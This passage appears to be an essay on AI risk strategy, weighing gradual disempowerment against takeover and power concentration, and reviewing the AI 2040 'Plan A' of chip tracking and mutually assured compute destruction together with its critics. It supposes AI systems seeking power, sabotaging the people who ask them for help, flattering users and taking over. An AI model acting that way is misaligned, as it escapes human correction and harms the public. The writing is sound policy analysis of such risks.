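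Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains leverage over them just as they lose their leverage over the state. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that governments could instead use AI taxes to give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. This seems better than an annual payment, although a government that had stopped caring about its citizens could still take the investments away.

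### Checks on who commands AI

Anyone mainly worried about power concentration would start with who can give orders to AI systems. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which makes a coup difficult. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may find AI attractive partly because it doesn't build its own power base or challenge authority out of personal conviction. An army of such systems would remove that protection against coups unless something replaced it.

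Governments could require officials from separate institutions to approve any major military order, and could keep records that courts and parliament can inspect. Developers could also train AI to refuse plainly illegal orders. These checks would need to exist before the army depended on AI, because a leader who already commanded obedient robots would have little reason to accept them.

AI companies need checks too. Kokotajlo warns that one to three of them could end up doing nearly all the world's work while choosing their systems' values in private. A slight bias in a popular chatbot might swing an election without anyone detecting it. He would require companies to publish exactly which values they train into their systems, and would give whistleblowers more protection. Voters and regulators could then object to those values, though publication wouldn't stop a company from choosing bad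 ones.

### Evidence for a deliberate handover

Supporters of a deliberate handover need evidence that AI can be trusted with work people can't check. Greenblatt treats this as a separate problem from power-seeking. Researchers might test this trustworthiness by giving an AI everything a government knew before some past decision and asking what it would have done. But the AI may have read about the outcome in training, and nobody knows what would have happened if the government had followed its advice.

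Forecasts would be a fairer test. A health ministry could ask an AI to predict the effects of ten new policies, seal the predictions and compare them with the results five years later. This would take five years however quickly AI improved, so anyone who might want to hand over decisions in the 2030s has a reason to start now. The record would be less useful if the ministry had replaced the AI several times by then. It would also show only whether the AI could predict results, not whether it would choose the right aims.

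Some remedies for gradual disempowerment would make it harder to hand control to aligned AI. Davidson thinks refusing to do so could be "a grave mistake", and he objects that Kulveit's group often seems to want humans to keep making decisions even after strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned. A law that reserved certain decisions for humans but required parliament to review it every ten years might satisfy both sides for a while, though they would still disagree about what evidence would justify changing it.

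### Whether work on the gradual route can wait

Davidson also argues that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time people see clear signs of a takeover or a coup, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or humans will be resisting them. Gradual disempowerment would instead happen visibly, over years. People would understand it far better than they do now, and they could use much more capable AI to deal with it. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose all power.

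This argument assumes the AI that people ask for help isn't sabotaging them. Davidson accepts this assumption because he thinks gradual disempowerment involves milder faults than sabotage. A commenter on Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* also gives him some support, observing that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes consider the consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

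Davidson is right that the problem would be visible. The main reply is that people may lose the means to correct it before they agree that they need them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". By the time people agree, strikes and protests may have lost their force, and officials who might have refused an order may no longer have jobs.

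Davidson's argument for waiting seems right about much of the theoretical work, but considerably weaker for baseline data and laws. A researcher might spend three years on a theory of ecosystem alignment that an AI could produce in an afternoon a few years later, and few people know how to begin such work now. But if nobody tests how well planning officers work without AI today, no future AI can go back and find out. Legal protections may also be easier to win while governments still need workers and soldiers, and some take decades to establish.

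### Where one more person would help most

Suppose the risk of a takeover is 20 per cent and 1,000 people work on it, while the risk of gradual disempowerment is 2 per cent and 20 people work on it. These numbers are invented. The first people to work on a problem usually do the most useful tasks, so suppose also that each doubling of the workforce removes the same fraction of the risk. The total benefit from N people is then proportional to k × R × ln(N), and one more person adds roughly

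k × R / N

where R is the risk and k is tractability, or how much difference the work makes. If k is 1 for both problems, one more person adds 20/1,000 = 0.02 units of benefit on the larger risk and 2/20 = 0.1 on the smaller. The smaller risk gains five times as much.

This is a reason for only some people to switch, because the advantage disappears once ten people work on takeover for every one on gradual disempowerment, matching the relative sizes of the risks. If nobody new joined, about 73 of the 1,000 people on takeover would move, leaving 927 there and 93 on gradual disempowerment.

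Other assumptions can reverse the result even for the next person:

| Assumption | One more person on the 20% risk | One more person on the 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems are equally tractable and neither can wait | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The larger risk is ten times as tractable | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Nine-tenths of the benefit on the smaller risk would come anyway from later work | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both of the last two | 0.20 | 0.01 |

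The second row is plausible because researchers can already test an AI for deception, whereas nobody knows how to align a whole economy. The third row describes Davidson's case for waiting. If someone with better AI could do nine-tenths of the work just as well later, doing it now gains only the remaining tenth. The first row still applies to tasks that can't wait, such as collecting baseline data.

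80,000 Hours compares problems similarly, by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Such reasoning may partly explain why the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more work on human takeovers than on misaligned AI. But the formula is too simple to choose a career by. In every row, a constitutional lawyer would probably help more by working on the smaller risk, and an interpretability expert by working on the larger one.

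### Work that helps on several routes

Research on making AI truthful is worth doing whichever view is right. An AI that told the truth about its own aims would make a takeover much harder. Leaders could ask it whether they were losing control, soldiers could ask whether an order was legal, and anyone considering a handover could ask what the AI was bad at. Companies might still prefer to sell AI that flatters its users, as Davidson suggests when arguing against his own view, so independent tests of truthfulness would matter too.

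Transparency has similarly wide benefits. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that AI companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained system). Outsiders could then check for unsafe training, and for values that served the company's owners. Tools for coordination would help too. Kulveit and colleagues mention conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, and tools that help large groups bargain. A delay in AI progress would give people more time to do all of this.

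Some safety goals also conflict. Strict obedience is a good defence against AI that seeks power, because people can correct an AI that does what it's told. But a strictly obedient AI would also help a general carry out a coup. If developers train it to refuse, they have to let it judge which orders are legitimate, and it could judge badly. A reasonable compromise would be an AI that refuses to take part in a coup but never resists being switched off or retrained. Plotters who controlled the training could still remove the refusal, so this safeguard also needs limits on who can retrain the AI.

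Openness can conflict with security, since published research helps careless rivals as well as outside inspectors. Delay also has drawbacks. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of *AI 2027*, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the longer people wait for aligned AI, the longer they face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without its help. He thinks a wait of decades could be justified, but not one of centuries.

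### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed attempt so far to deal with several of these dangers together. *AI 2040* describes its Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of" and as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

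The two governments first find the world's AI chips. They could locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of them, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The chips go into licensed data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies keep developing AI, but under a shared limit on its abilities that rises over time. They publish their research, which lets other companies and countries catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and billions of copies of it work on alignment and other problems.

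To discourage cheating, each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. America's might be in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival country. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction.

Plan A deals with takeover by buying time and keeping AI under guard, and with power concentration by spreading AI widely and exposing how companies train it. It also includes a limited handover around 2040, when the AI gets the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons if people are very certain that it is aligned. In Alexander's account, the American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI would refuse to help with a coup.

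The plan seems weakest against gradual disempowerment. Under it, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and most people live on a citizens' dividend. This is very close to the situation Kulveit's group fears, and Kokotajlo warns about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Alexander reports a hope that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians choose well. That may work if voters keep real power, but advice alone wouldn't restore power they had lost.

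### What could go wrong with Plan A

Davidson's main objection to Plan A, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that it keeps adding computing power while holding back software. If the deal broke down, AI could then improve itself far faster than it would have without the deal. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this process about five times as fast. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so the process would be about 5² = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040. Improvements that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

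The threat of destroying the cheat's data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. As with nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but hand AI one of the most dangerous decisions in the plan, perhaps years before the handover in 2040.

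He leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting AI improve slowly through software. One drawback is that better software may produce smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow, while extra computing power lets developers use large models that reason in readable text. Secret projects could also steal software more easily than chips. But governments could add chips later if progress through software proved too dangerous, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

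How much weight someone gives this objection depends heavily on how likely they think an AI takeover is without a deal. If AI were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster disaster would hardly be worse. If the risk were 10 per cent and computing power were the main thing holding AI back, Plan A could make matters much worse by removing that obstacle.

The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, thinks the AI 2040 plan explains how each country could cripple the other's economy but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. When Chinese and American regulators disagree in the story, their presidents bargain and threaten each other. Radar can detect a missile launch, but to judge whether a piece of AI research was dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement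 would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better one. That comparison is fair, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign.

1a3orn also worries about surveillance. By his account, the plan limits AI that keeps no record of consumers' questions to the equivalent of 100,000 advanced chips worldwide, but allows up to 100 billion for AI without that protection. In an economy that runs on AI, governments could watch nearly everything. The same author answered that the other likely futures would be worse for privacy and that Plan A could still work with much more private use. A commenter argued that for every plan that spreads power, a very similar one concentrates it, and that the governments in charge would prefer the plan that concentrates power. This is a serious problem for Plan A, though having no plan wouldn't avoid it.

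Mowshowitz collected other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would rather shut down the development of superintelligence completely. He expects humans and AI working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks that trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly as powerful as Plan A assumes. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to accept the plan's drawbacks.

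Plan A's proponents put the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. But Greenblatt thinks a partial or badly executed version would still help, because inspections and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. Engineers could start building the inspection equipment now, and governments could begin tracking chips.

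Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would make AI companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research. He expects this to slow China as well, even without a treaty, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances.
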